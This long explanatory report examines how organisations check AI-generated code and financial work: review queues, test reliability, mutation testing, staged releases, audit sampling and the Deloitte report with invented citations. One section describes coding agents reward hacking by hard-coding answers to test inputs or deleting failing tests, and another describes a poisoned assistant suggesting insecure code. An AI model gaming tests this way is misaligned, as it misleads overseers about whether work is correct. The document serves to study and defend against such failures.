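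The share of changes that programmers later reversed stayed flat, but the number of changes doubled, so the number of bad ones doubled too. That share also leaves out bad changes that nobody noticed. The company's target counted a change as a success once somebody had approved and merged it, which gave engineers little reason to look for problems. Evidence from one company isn't enough to show that the target caused the silent approvals, but it is a plausible explanation.

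Vendors report much larger effects. Faros AI, which sells engineering analytics, found that median time in review rose by 441.5% and the number of changes merged without review rose by 31.3%, according to *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026). The increase in review time is about eight times what Chen and Stratton found. Faros compared each organisation's periods of lowest and highest AI use, so its figures also include the effects of anything else that changed between those periods.

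Reviewsaur's *The State of Code Review 2026* (2026) reports that a third of changes in team projects had no approval and that 62% of approvals contained no words. Reviewsaur sells a quiz that reviewers take before approving a change, so it has an interest in making silent approvals look bad. A reviewer who approves without comment may also have read the change carefully and had nothing to add.

Using AI to review code does not seem to be enough to clear the backlog of reviews. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. Those who used AI for review had no less difficulty keeping up than those who didn't, though the busiest reviewers may have been the most likely to try it. Developers rated it more helpful to make authors do more of the checking before they submit a change.

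Osmani (2026), *AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works*, proposes a short form on which whoever submits a change has to state its purpose, show evidence that it works, give its level of risk, say which parts AI wrote, and name one or two points that need a person's judgment. Some open-source projects limit what enters review, as Naito recommends for patent offices and journals. The project that develops Ghostty, a terminal program, automatically closes pull requests from contributors whom no maintainer has vouched for.

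### Whether developers notice flaws

Longer reviews help only if reviewers can find the flaws. Most experiments on this used AI models from 2023 or earlier, which made more mistakes than current models. People's habits have probably changed less than the models have.

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Neil Perry and colleagues gave 47 people security-related programming tasks. Those with an AI assistant wrote significantly less secure code but were more likely to believe it was secure. *Lost at C* (Sandoval and colleagues, 2023) found a much smaller effect. Among 58 students, those with an assistant produced critical security bugs at a rate at most 10% higher than those without.

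In *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (2024), Sanghak Oh and colleagues tested developers with an assistant set up to suggest insecure code. Professional developers who used this ChatGPT-like tool were more likely to produce insecure code than those who used a simpler completion tool or no tool, even though they could read the suggestions before accepting them.

People hired to review code miss many bugs. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), OpenAI researchers had people insert bugs into code written by ChatGPT. AI critics caught more of these bugs than human contractors did, but also reported more problems that didn't exist. Contractors working with an AI critic caught about as many bugs as the AI alone and reported fewer false problems.

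In *Less is More* (2022), Larissa Braz and colleagues had 150 developers review code that contained a security flaw. Asking them to focus on security raised the odds of finding the flaw about eightfold, and a checklist didn't significantly improve on that. General warnings to be careful did little in the experiments on rare targets and AI advice, so the instruction probably worked because it told reviewers what kind of flaw to look for. A company could ask one reviewer to look only for security flaws in any change that handles passwords or payments.

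None of these experiments had people read hundreds of sound changes for each flawed one, as a reviewer of good AI code might.

### Sorting changes by predicted risk

Meta has tried to reserve its reviewers' time for the code changes most likely to cause trouble. In *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024) trained models on past changes that had caused severe faults, so that the company could hold back the riskiest new changes. Meta first used the models' risk scores to let low-risk changes through during code freezes, when it otherwise allowed no changes.

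The scores became more important as the amount of code grew. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers' changes became 105.9% longer in a year and that each developer submitted 51% more of them. If both figures cover the same changes, each developer now produces about three times as much code.

Adams and colleagues give the example of a risk score that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that would cause an incident. If 5% of all changes would cause one, which is roughly the share that *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) found at Amazon's Prime Video, the 100 changes flagged out of 1,000 would include 30 of the 50 bad ones. Errors would no longer be rare for a reviewer who read only the flagged changes, because 30% of them would be bad. The other 900 changes would still contain 20 bad ones, or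 2.2%.

Meta now merges some code changes without human review. Its system, RADAR, applies three checks to most changes written by AI. Fixed rules first exclude sensitive code, such as code subject to financial reporting law. The change must then be among the safest 20% by risk score, or the safest 50% if it comes from a source with a good record. Finally, an AI reviewer reads the change, and its confidence that the change contains only safe kinds of edit must be at least 8 out of 10. If the change passes, RADAR merges it after a delay, during which a person can reject it.

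A source here is a set of instructions for one kind of job, such as removing unused code. To qualify, it needs 60 days without an incident and few reversed changes. RADAR also limits how many of each source's changes can go through each day. This is much like the reduced inspection that factories give reliable suppliers, but the daily limit caps the damage if a source's quality suddenly falls.

By the time of the paper, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720. The changes it reviewed had one-fiftieth the incident rate of other changes, and programmers reversed them a third as often. These comparisons are weak evidence of whether AI review is as good as human review, because RADAR handles the changes least likely to cause trouble. In the 10% example above, unflagged changes have about one-thirteenth the incident rate of flagged ones before anybody reviews either group.

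Adams and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't causal. They also say that safety held up when Meta extended eligibility from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, but they don't report separate incident rates before and after the expansion. Their claim that RADAR cut the median time to close a change by "over 330%" can't be right as worded, since a duration can't fall by more than 100%.

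Meta could get better evidence by sending a random share of eligible changes to human reviewers and comparing the later incident rate of those changes with that of the rest. Incidents are so rare among eligible changes that the comparison might need a very large sample, but at up to 25,000 changes a day, Meta could collect one.

### AI reviewers at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic runs its own AI reviewer on nearly every pull request. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that 54% of the company's pull requests now get substantive comments, up from 16%. The system found problems in 84% of changes longer than 1,000 lines and 31% of those shorter than 50, according to InfoQ (2026). Engineers marked fewer than 1% of its findings as incorrect. A person still has to approve each change.

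OpenAI also has AI review every pull request. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the reviewer commented on 36% of changes written entirely by Codex, the company's coding agent. Those comments led to code changes 46% of the time, compared with 53% for comments on human-written changes.

Anthropic's rejection rate of under 1% and OpenAI's implied rate of about half measure different things. Anthropic's rate leaves out bad comments that engineers ignore without marking them as incorrect, so false alarms could be much more common than 1%. OpenAI's rate may include correct comments that engineers didn't act on because they were trivial. Neither company reports what share of all comments proved correct when checked, or what share of the bugs in its own code the AI reviewer catches. Without those figures, it is unclear whether a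 reviewer that comments on more changes is also catching more bugs.

OpenAI deliberately accepted a somewhat lower catch rate in return for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. Trębacz and colleagues express the value of a comment as

(chance it is right × cost saved) − cost of checking it − (chance it is wrong × cost of a false alarm)

Suppose a comment takes five minutes to check and a false alarm wastes another ten. If catching the bug would save two hours, the comment is worth making when it has at least a 12% chance of being right. If catching it would save only ten minutes, the chance must be at least 75%. A company should therefore let the reviewer raise even doubtful objections to payment code, but not to a script that one person will run once.

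The same underlying model writes and reviews Codex's code, so the writer and reviewer are likely to miss some of the same errors. Trębacz and colleagues watch for this by comparing the reviewer's results on Codex's changes with its results on people's changes, and consider it similarly effective on both. When they gave the reviewer less computing time, however, its ability to find known bugs fell more for AI-written code than for human-written code. The test covered only bugs that people had already confirmed, so it couldn't reveal any that both people and the model had missed.

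Few projects use an AI reviewer from another company. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) found that an AI product from a different company or team had reviewed only about 1.6% of the pull requests that could be attributed to a particular agent. In a November 2026 survey of 377 engineers and managers, 47% said their organisations relied on AI agents to review the code those agents wrote (Kerner, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, 2026). A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey, but the result fits the GitHub data.

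### Senior approval at Amazon

In March 2026, Amazon's shopping site went down for about six hours, one of four serious incidents in a week. The Financial Times reported that Amazon had called engineers to a meeting about outages, some linked to AI coding tools. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *‘Proceed with caution’* that Amazon would require senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues.

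Amazon denied this, writing that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, that none involved AI-written code, and that it had introduced no new approval requirement. In that incident, an engineer had followed wrong advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon nevertheless called the cause "unrelated to AI" and blamed its systems for letting one team's mistake spread too far.

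*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes evidence that Amazon's managers were more worried than the company's reply suggests. An early version of the meeting document named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, but somebody removed the phrase before the meeting. According to CNBC, a senior executive also planned to add "controlled friction" to changes affecting the most critical parts of the shop.

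If Amazon's account of the incident is right, a rule about AI-written code would not have prevented it. A senior engineer could have stopped the mistake only by knowing that the wiki was out of date or by checking the advice against a better source.

The reported rule would also cover too many changes. At the company that He and colleagues studied, about 90% of pull requests were AI-authored by April 2026, so senior engineers would have had to approve nearly everything their junior colleagues submitted. Their time would be better spent on extra checks of changes to the most critical systems, whether a person or an AI wrote them. One engineer told Chen and Stratton that his or her company had introduced a senior-approval rule after AI-generated changes caused outages, but nobody seems to have published results from such a rule.

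### When passing tests means little

Automated tests take no reviewer time, so a company with a long review queue will be tempted to rely on them. A passed test is better or worse evidence depending on who wrote the test. Suppose 5% of an agent's code changes are wrong and the tests never fail a correct change. If somebody else wrote the tests and they catch 80% of the wrong changes, about 1% of the changes that pass are wrong. If the agent wrote the tests and they catch only 20%, about 4% of the changes that pass are wrong, which is only slightly below the original 5%.

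An agent's own tests can miss its errors because they are based on the same misunderstandings as its code. Suppose a shop wants free delivery on orders of £50 or more, but the agent takes this to mean orders over £50. It writes code that charges for delivery on a £50 order and a test that checks for the charge. The test passes, but it will fail if somebody later corrects the code.

Agents can also pass tests by cheating. An agent might write code that recognises the test's input and returns the expected answer, or delete a test that keeps failing. Researchers call this reward hacking. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures reward hacking across 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds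 Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

These scenarios aren't a sample of ordinary programming, so a company shouldn't expect the same rates in its own work. But even a rate of 0.8% would mean 80 cases in 10,000 tasks, and the tests wouldn't reveal them, because the cheating is meant to pass the tests. The wide gap between models is another reason to repeat the audit after changing models.

The main protection is to keep some tests where the coding agent can't read or edit them. A person, or an agent from another company, can write these tests from the original request before anybody writes the code. A person should also review any change that deletes or weakens an existing test, however safe the rest of the change looks.

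### Testing the tests

*Mutation testing* measures how good a set of tests is by putting small faults into the code and counting how many the tests catch. It resembles planting errors to test reviewers, but a program can plant thousands of faults and check the results without taking up anyone's time.

In a correct version of the shop's delivery code, orders of £50 or more get free delivery and smaller orders are charged £5. Two tests check that delivery costs £5 for a £20 order and nothing for an £80 order. Both tests pass, and together they run every line of the code, so they get a perfect score on a common measure called *code coverage*.

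A mutation tool makes one small change to the code, reruns the tests, restores the code and moves on to the next change. Each altered version is a *mutant*. The tests catch a mutant if at least one of them fails; otherwise it survives.

| Change to the code | Result with the two tests | Result after adding a £50 order |
|---|---|---|
| Free delivery for orders under £50 instead of £50 or more | Caught | Caught |
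| Delivery costs £6 instead of £5 | Caught | Caught |
| Free delivery only for orders over £50 | Survives | Caught |
| Free delivery starts at £60 | Survives | Caught |

The two tests catch half the mutants, despite their perfect coverage. Adding a test for an order of exactly £50 catches the rest. A mutant that started free delivery at £45 would still survive until somebody added a test for an order of £49.

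Some mutants survive because they don't change what the program does. If all prices are in whole pounds, "more than £49" means the same as "£50 or more", and no test can distinguish them. Programmers waste time on these false alarms. Rerunning the tests for every mutant also takes a lot of computing power, so Google applies the method mainly to the lines a programmer has just changed, and shows some of the surviving mutants during code review.

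*Does Mutation Testing Improve Testing Practices?* (Goran Petrović and colleagues, 2021) analysed almost 15 million mutants at Google. Programmers who used mutation testing wrote more tests, and fewer mutants survived over time. The study also examined past changes that had introduced serious bugs. For about 70% of the bugs, mutation testing would have shown the programmer a surviving mutant connected to the fault. It could have prevented at most that share, since the programmer might have ignored the warning.

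Meta uses language models to write both mutants, which are copies of code with deliberate faults, and the tests that catch them. In *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (2025), Christopher Foster and colleagues applied this method to 10,795 pieces of Android code, looking for faults that could expose private data. The system produced 9,095 mutants and 571 tests. Engineers who tried it accepted 73% of the tests but judged only 36% relevant to privacy.

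Mutation testing is a good way to check tests that an agent wrote, because a test that checks nothing catches no mutants. It doesn't help when the agent has misunderstood the request. Tests that wrongly require a charge for a £50 order could catch every mutant of the faulty code and still let the fault through. Somebody has to compare the tests with what the shop asked for, which is usually quicker than reading all the code.

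### Releasing gradually and undoing mistakes

Staged release limits how much harm each wrong change does once it gets past review, but it doesn't lower the share that get past. The company first sends a small share of its traffic to the new version, often called a *canary*, and compares its failure rate with the old version's. If the new version fails more often, software automatically restores the old one. Otherwise, the company gradually moves the rest of its traffic to the new version.

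Suppose a service handles a million requests an hour, and a faulty change breaks 2% of them. If the company releases the change to everyone and takes an hour to notice, 20,000 requests fail. If it sends 1% of requests to the new version and automatically restores the old one after five minutes, about 17 fail.

This also changes how much review is worthwhile beforehand. In Lijo's example, reducing the time lost to a missed error from ten hours to one raises the break-even error rate from 0.85% to 10%. A company with reliable rollback can therefore reasonably merge many small changes with little or no human review, as long as the worst they can cause is a brief, visible failure.

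A canary release can easily miss rare faults. If a service handles a million requests an hour and sends 1% of them to the new version, a fault that breaks one request in 50,000 has an 82% chance of causing no failures in the first hour. After full release, it would break about 20 requests an hour. Monitoring also has to cover the right kind of failure. Wrongly charging £5 for delivery on a £50 order doesn't crash anything, so only somebody who monitors delivery charges or reads customers' complaints would notice.

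Restoring the old version doesn't always repair the damage. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update without a staged release and withdrew it 78 minutes later. By then about 8.5 million Windows computers had crashed, and many could no longer receive the correction, so people had to repair them by hand. On a smaller scale, restoring the old version may not recover data that a change deleted or payments it sent. A security flaw may cause no failures until an attacker finds it, so a canary release can run normally for weeks while the flaw is open to anyone.

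## Financial analysis, audit and banking

Automated tests work in software because somebody has written down what the program should do. Financial work often has published figures to check against in a similar way, because listed US companies publish their accounts with a machine-readable label on each figure. A program can compare the figures in an AI-written brief with the published ones and recalculate any margin or growth rate. These checks can't cover forecasts, opinions about why sales fell, or risks that the brief leaves out.

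### Tracing a figure to the right period

Suppose an analyst asks an AI system for a company's results from April to June. The company's quarterly filing has one column for those three months and another for the year so far.

| | Three months to June | Six months to June |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $2.6 billion | $5.0 billion |
| Net income | $260 million | $450 million |
| Net margin | 10% | 9% |

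The draft reports that the company earned $450 million on revenue of $5.0 billion in the second quarter, a margin of 9%. Both amounts actually come from the filing's six-month column. A text search doesn't reveal the error because both amounts are in the filing, and recalculating the margin doesn't reveal it because 9% is correct for those amounts. A comparison with the same quarter last year might, because revenue would seem to have roughly doubled. But if the AI system also took last year's figure from the six-month column, the growth rate would look normal.

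The reliable check is to look up each figure by its name and dates. The labels in the filing include a start and end date, so a program can find revenue from April 1 to June 30 and see that it was $2.6 billion. US quarterly filings usually give cash flow only for the year to date, so to get the figure for the second quarter, the program has to subtract the first quarter's cash flow from the six-month total.

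In the first quarter of the financial year, the two periods are the same, so a firm that tests its AI system only on first-quarter filings will never see this error.

In Lijo's experiment on company filings, the AI reviewer caught every planted error when it had to look up all nine figures, so there is little reason to check only a sample of figures that a program can look up. People's time is better spent on the rest of the brief. For example, they can judge whether the filing supports a claim that demand in Asia drove the growth, and they can start from the filing to notice if the brief leaves out a large lawsuit. The review screen should make clear that the program checked only the figures, since a green tick beside each one could make the whole brief look verified.

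### Looking for errors in the accounts themselves

Looking a figure up in its source doesn't help when the source may be wrong, as when a bank reads a borrower's own accounts. The checker must instead look for figures that contradict each other. *FinVerBench* (Panda, 2026) tested how well programs and language models do this, using the annual accounts of 43 large US companies. Each faulty copy of the accounts contained one altered figure, usually changed by 0.5% to 20%.

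A simple program checked 15 relationships, such as whether assets equal liabilities plus equity. It caught 52.8% of the errors and raised no false alarms. It found every error that broke a link between two statements, such as a mismatch in net income between the income statement and the cash flow statement. It found only 14.2% of errors in comparisons between years. At its strictest setting, detection depended on whether a rule covered the altered figure, and the size of the error hardly mattered.

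With more rules added, for a total of 30, the program caught every error but also flagged every correct set of accounts. Some of the new rules treated the visible items as if they made up the whole total. For example, one compared capital spending with total cash spent on investment, which also includes acquisitions.

Most of the language models made the same mistake. The next table covers 105 sets of accounts, 43 of them correct.

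| Checker | Catch rate | False alarms, as a share of correct accounts | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program with 15 rules | 51.6% | 0% | 71.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50.0% | 20.9% | 61.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66.1% | 51.2% | 59.0% |
| Seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 59.0% |

The seven models in the last row objected to everything, so their objections did not help separate correct accounts from incorrect ones. Two others objected to 95.3% of the correct accounts. One of them, GPT-4.1, added up Cisco's cash, unpaid customer bills and inventory, got $18.2 billion, and reported a conflict with total current assets of $35.0 billion. Its arithmetic was right, but the accounts it was given left out Cisco's other current assets. Panda's instructions may have encouraged this by listing simplified sums to check, so the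 same models might do much better with different instructions.

Claude Sonnet 4 got a perfect score partly because some altered figures were easy to spot by their decimals, such as $534.66 million in accounts that otherwise used whole millions. After Panda rounded these figures, the model's catch rate fell to 79.0%. It still raised no false alarms on the 43 correct accounts, but that sample is too small to show that false alarms are rare. The true rate could be as high as about 8%. Among 10,000 accounts, 100 of them wrong, a checker like this would catch 79 of the wrong ones and might raise anywhere from zero to about 800 false alarms.

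Claude Sonnet 4 is also older than Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, which both flagged problems in every correct set of accounts. A bank that has tested one model as a checker therefore needs to test any newer model before switching to it, even if the newer one is better at most other work.

Panda also summarises two other 2026 benchmarks that had models answer questions instead of finding errors. In *FinSheet-Bench*, the accuracy of the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, fell from 82.4% to 48.6% on complex spreadsheets. That model is from 2025, so current models would probably score higher. In *Fin-RATE*, accuracy dropped by 18.6% on questions about changes over time. The drops still suggest that a firm should measure its error rate separately for simple lookups, calculations and comparisons across years.

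### What banks and professional firms report

American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* (June 2026) reports a survey of 230 US bank professionals by Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance services to banks. Asked which human factor posed the greatest risk to their AI safety, 34% chose automation bias, the tendency of reviewers to trust AI too much. Another 27% chose misaligned incentives, 21% a skills gap and 17% staff use of unapproved AI.

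The survey measured bankers' concerns, not how many errors their reviewers miss. The top two answers may also describe much the same problem. Elaine Duffus of Wolters Kluwer pointed out that people rewarded for speed will probably defer to the AI.

Checking AI output thoroughly can take longer than doing the work by hand. Patrick Hall of George Washington University gave the example of an AI agent that prepares loan documents in three minutes, after which a person spends 11 hours verifying them. If an experienced employee could have prepared them in eight hours, the bank has lost about three hours. Hall suspects that companies are tempted to leave verification time out of their figures.

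An eleven-hour check can still be worthwhile. If 5% of the files contain a serious error and the check always finds it, checking is worthwhile when a missed error costs more than 220 hours of work, or $22,000 at $100 an hour. A mistake in a large commercial loan could easily cost more than that. For a small personal loan, the bank would do better to check only the income, the amount and the borrower's identity.

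Leigh Coney, a consultant, suggests several untested ways to keep reviewers alert. Companies could plant errors and share the results anonymously with the whole team, study the errors that reviewers missed, rotate reviews between teams, appoint a weekly "AI skeptic" and bring in outside experts. Outside experts may notice what insiders have stopped seeing, but they know less about the client, so they might be more useful for auditing finished work than for approving drafts.

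Coney also proposes asking reviewers how confident they are before and after they check an output, and treating high confidence with low accuracy as a sign of complacency. This test can miss complacency entirely when errors are rare. Suppose 1% of drafts are wrong, and a reviewer approves all of them unread while saying she is 99% confident in each. Her confidence matches her accuracy, but she has caught none of the errors. The bank should therefore look at her confidence in the drafts that were wrong, which it can identify only by planting errors or auditing her work.

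Solon and McBurney report on interviews by King's College London with senior staff at 11 professional service firms, many of whom described a "20-60-20 rule". People do the first 20% of a task, AI does the middle 60%, and people do the last 20%. The rule helps with planning, but it doesn't measure how many errors people catch in the last 20%. A fixed share is also a poor way to set checking time, because a long internal memo would get more time than a short letter to a regulator.

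### Validating the model

Banks have long checked the statistical models that estimate, for example, how many borrowers will default. In *model validation*, specialists test whether a model works as intended, usually before the bank first uses it. US regulators set out their expectations in 2011 in a letter known as SR 11-7. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and the two other federal bank regulators replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

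The new guidance keeps the idea of *effective challenge*, in which experts criticise a model and get it changed if necessary. They need to understand the subject, be independent enough to stay objective, and have enough standing in the bank for others to act on their findings. A junior employee who approves AI drafts written for her own manager would lack at least the standing.

The guidance doesn't cover generative AI or AI agents because the regulators consider them novel and rapidly evolving, but banks are still supposed to work out suitable controls for them. The guidance isn't binding, and regulators expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC says that it and the other two regulators plan to ask for information about how banks use AI, including generative AI and agents. As of July 9, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI*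 (2026) still described that request as planned.

*Outcomes analysis*, an established method in which a bank compares a model's outputs with what later happened, is difficult to apply to generative AI. If a model predicts that 2% of borrowers will default and 4% do, the bank eventually finds out. It cannot detect a wrong summary of a loan application this way, because most borrowers repay even if the summary overstated their income, and those who default may do so for other reasons. Instead, somebody has to compare a random sample of summaries with the applications.

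The guidance also recommends considering the combined risk of models that share data, assumptions or methods. An example would be using the same language model to write loan summaries and check them.

### Records of what the AI wrote

FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, applies its existing rules to generative AI. The *GenAI* section of its 2026 oversight report suggests that firms store prompts and outputs, record which version of the model they used, and have people regularly check outputs for errors. The most common use among FINRA's members is summarising documents and extracting information from them.

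These records would let a firm trace mistakes to a model version. If the firm discovered that an update had started confusing quarterly and six-month figures, it could find every brief the new version wrote, instead of rechecking everything or guessing which briefs were affected. But FINRA doesn't specify how many outputs to check or what error rate is acceptable, so a firm could keep complete records without reviewing them.

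FINRA's 2026 report, released on December 9, 2025, was also the first of its annual reports to discuss the risks of AI agents, according to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). Ruppert's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* lists agents that FINRA's members are beginning to explore, including ones that look for insider trading or carry out trades. FINRA suggests that firms decide where a person has to oversee an agent and how to limit what it can do. For trades, oversight and limits have to apply before the trade is made, because reversing a mistake may mean buying the shares back at a worse price.

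### Two people for one payment

In *maker-checker* control, one employee prepares a payment and another has to approve it before the bank sends the money. The rule guards against fraud as well as error, since a dishonest employee would need an accomplice.

A bank can easily weaken this control by accident when AI prepares the payment. If an employee asks an agent to set up a transfer and then approves it herself, the records may show a maker and a checker, but only one person was involved. The bank should count the employee who instructs the agent as the maker and require somebody else to approve the transfer.

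A second or third approver may make the same mistake as the first. In August 2020, Citibank meant to pay about $7.8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon, but sent them almost $900 million. The three people who approved the payment all believed that changing one software setting would keep the loan's principal inside the bank, but they needed to change three. No AI was involved, but approvers who misunderstand how an AI agent works could fail in the same way.

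One remedy is to have the checker re-enter the amount and recipient from the original invoice without seeing the maker's entry. Software compares the two entries and blocks the payment if they differ. This takes longer than clicking "approve", but the checker can't do it without looking at the invoice. Re-entry alone would not have been enough in the Revlon case, because the approvers knew what they meant to pay. The software would also have had to show them the total amount leaving the bank.

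### Sampling by value

Auditors of company accounts can't examine every transaction either, so they have developed ways to focus on the transactions that involve the most money. In *monetary unit sampling*, an auditor selects individual dollars instead of invoices, then checks the invoice that each selected dollar belongs to. Larger invoices contain more dollars, so they are more likely to be checked.

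Suppose an AI system enters 10,000 invoices, worth $50 million in total, into a company's accounts. An auditor selects every 500,000th dollar, 100 in all, and checks the invoices that contain them. An invoice for $500,000 is certain to be checked, one for $50,000 has a one in ten chance, and one for $500 has a one in a thousand chance. If she finds no errors, then by the rule of three the accounts probably overstate the invoices by no more than about 3%, or $1.5 million.

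The method is bad at catching amounts entered too low. If the AI system enters a $50,000 invoice as $500, the auditor's chance of selecting it falls from one in ten to one in a thousand. If the system skips the invoice, she cannot select it.

To find omissions, auditors also work in the opposite direction, from source records to the accounts. They pick deliveries from the warehouse records, or payments made after the end of the year, and check that the accounts include them. Checking in both directions also suits any AI summary, since a reviewer can find what is missing only by starting from the source.

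When an AI tool reads all 10,000 of a company's invoices, the company still needs a sample checked to learn what the tool missed, though auditors may be tempted to stop sampling. The Financial Reporting Council, which regulates auditors in Britain, warns in its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) that such tools can cover every item but may provide less conclusive evidence about each. Using the tool can still correct far more invoices than checking a sample of 100 would.

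### Whether audit firms measure the effect

The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) examined how Britain's six largest audit firms approve and monitor automated tools. All six tested tools before using them in audits, but none formally measured how the tools affected audit quality. The firms mostly counted how many teams used a tool, typically to manage software licences. One firm compared usage with a target.

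Usage figures don't show whether a tool improves audits or makes them worse. A usage target could do harm if it encourages teams to rely on a tool that doesn't suit the client.

The evidence dates from 2024, when the firms told the FRC that they wanted to develop their monitoring further, and they may have done so since. They then used generative AI mainly for chatbots and other office help, so the finding mostly concerns older software that analyses transactions. Their monitoring at that point is still a poor starting point for more powerful tools. A firm could begin by having an experienced auditor redo a random sample of AI-assisted work by hand and compare the conclusions.

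Most of the firms formally retested a tool only after it changed, and they generally relied on the person in charge of the tool to notice the change. One firm required a new test at least every three years. That might be enough for a stable program, but it is not nearly often enough for a language model that its provider can update without notice.

The FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) describes the guidance that followed in March 2026 as the first from any audit regulator on generative and agentic AI. The guidance recommends monitoring the quality of tools' outputs and any patterns in their failures. It also suggests automatic checks that an output cites its sources, falls within a plausible range and is numerically consistent. These checks take little effort, but the six-month figures in the earlier example could pass all of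 them.

One of the FRC's hypothetical examples is a tool that summarises the minutes of a client's board meetings. It gives each passage an identifier, which the summary has to cite. It then summarises each meeting separately, looks for themes across all of them, and combines the results. The tool is instructed to include a matter when in doubt. This should reduce omissions, but it also lengthens the summary, so the auditor may need to read a lot that doesn't matter.

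The guidance distinguishes deficient outputs from the misuse of good ones. For example, a tool may correctly find and summarise every lease in a set of contracts. If an auditor mistakes this for a summary of everything in the contracts, she may miss a promise that the company should have recorded as a liability. Checking the tool's outputs would not reveal this error, because it is in the auditor's conclusion, so somebody also has to check the finished audit work.

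The FRC suggests that reviewers form an independent view to compare with the tool's output, such as their own list of the main risks in the accounts. The experiments on answering before seeing the AI's answer suggest that reviewers should write this list before they see the tool's output. The FRC leaves the acceptable number of deficient outputs to professional judgment, and says that less review may be appropriate when a tool does well in testing and staff know how to use it. Reducing review is reasonable only if the firm keeps measuring how often the tool's outputs are deficient.

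### The Deloitte report in Australia

In December 2024, Australia's employment department hired the accounting and consulting firm Deloitte to review the IT system that automatically penalises jobseekers. The contract was worth A$439,000 (about US$290,000), according to Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI*. The department published the report in July 2025.

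The report cited academic papers that didn't exist and contained an invented quotation from a federal court judgment (Fortune, 2025). Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher in health and welfare law, spotted the errors and alerted the media. In an enquiry that the employment department (DEWR) has released, a journalist questioned works attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, including a book cited with exact page numbers.

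Newsday reports that Rudge considered the false quotation more serious than the false references because the review was effectively an audit of whether the department was following the law. A misquoted judgment could change what the government believed it was allowed to do, whereas a reader could ignore an invented paper and still trust the analysis. The court case was real, although Storyboard18 describes it as fabricated, so looking up its name would not have exposed the false quotation.

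The department posted a corrected version on October 3 that removed more than a dozen of the earlier errors, according to Region. Deloitte agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee, and a senator called for a full refund. In a letter on October 14, Deloitte (2025) apologised to the head of the department.

This was a consulting report, not an audit of a company's accounts, and one case can't show how often such firms make this kind of mistake. Both Deloitte and its client missed the errors, which were found only because an outsider who knew the field happened to read the references. Few consulting reports for private companies will have such a reader.

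A client can protect itself by checking some references before making the final payment. If a tenth of them are invented, checking ten at random has a 65% chance of finding at least one, and checking thirty has a 96% chance. The client should also check every quotation from a law or a judgment, since there are usually only a few and the client may act on them.
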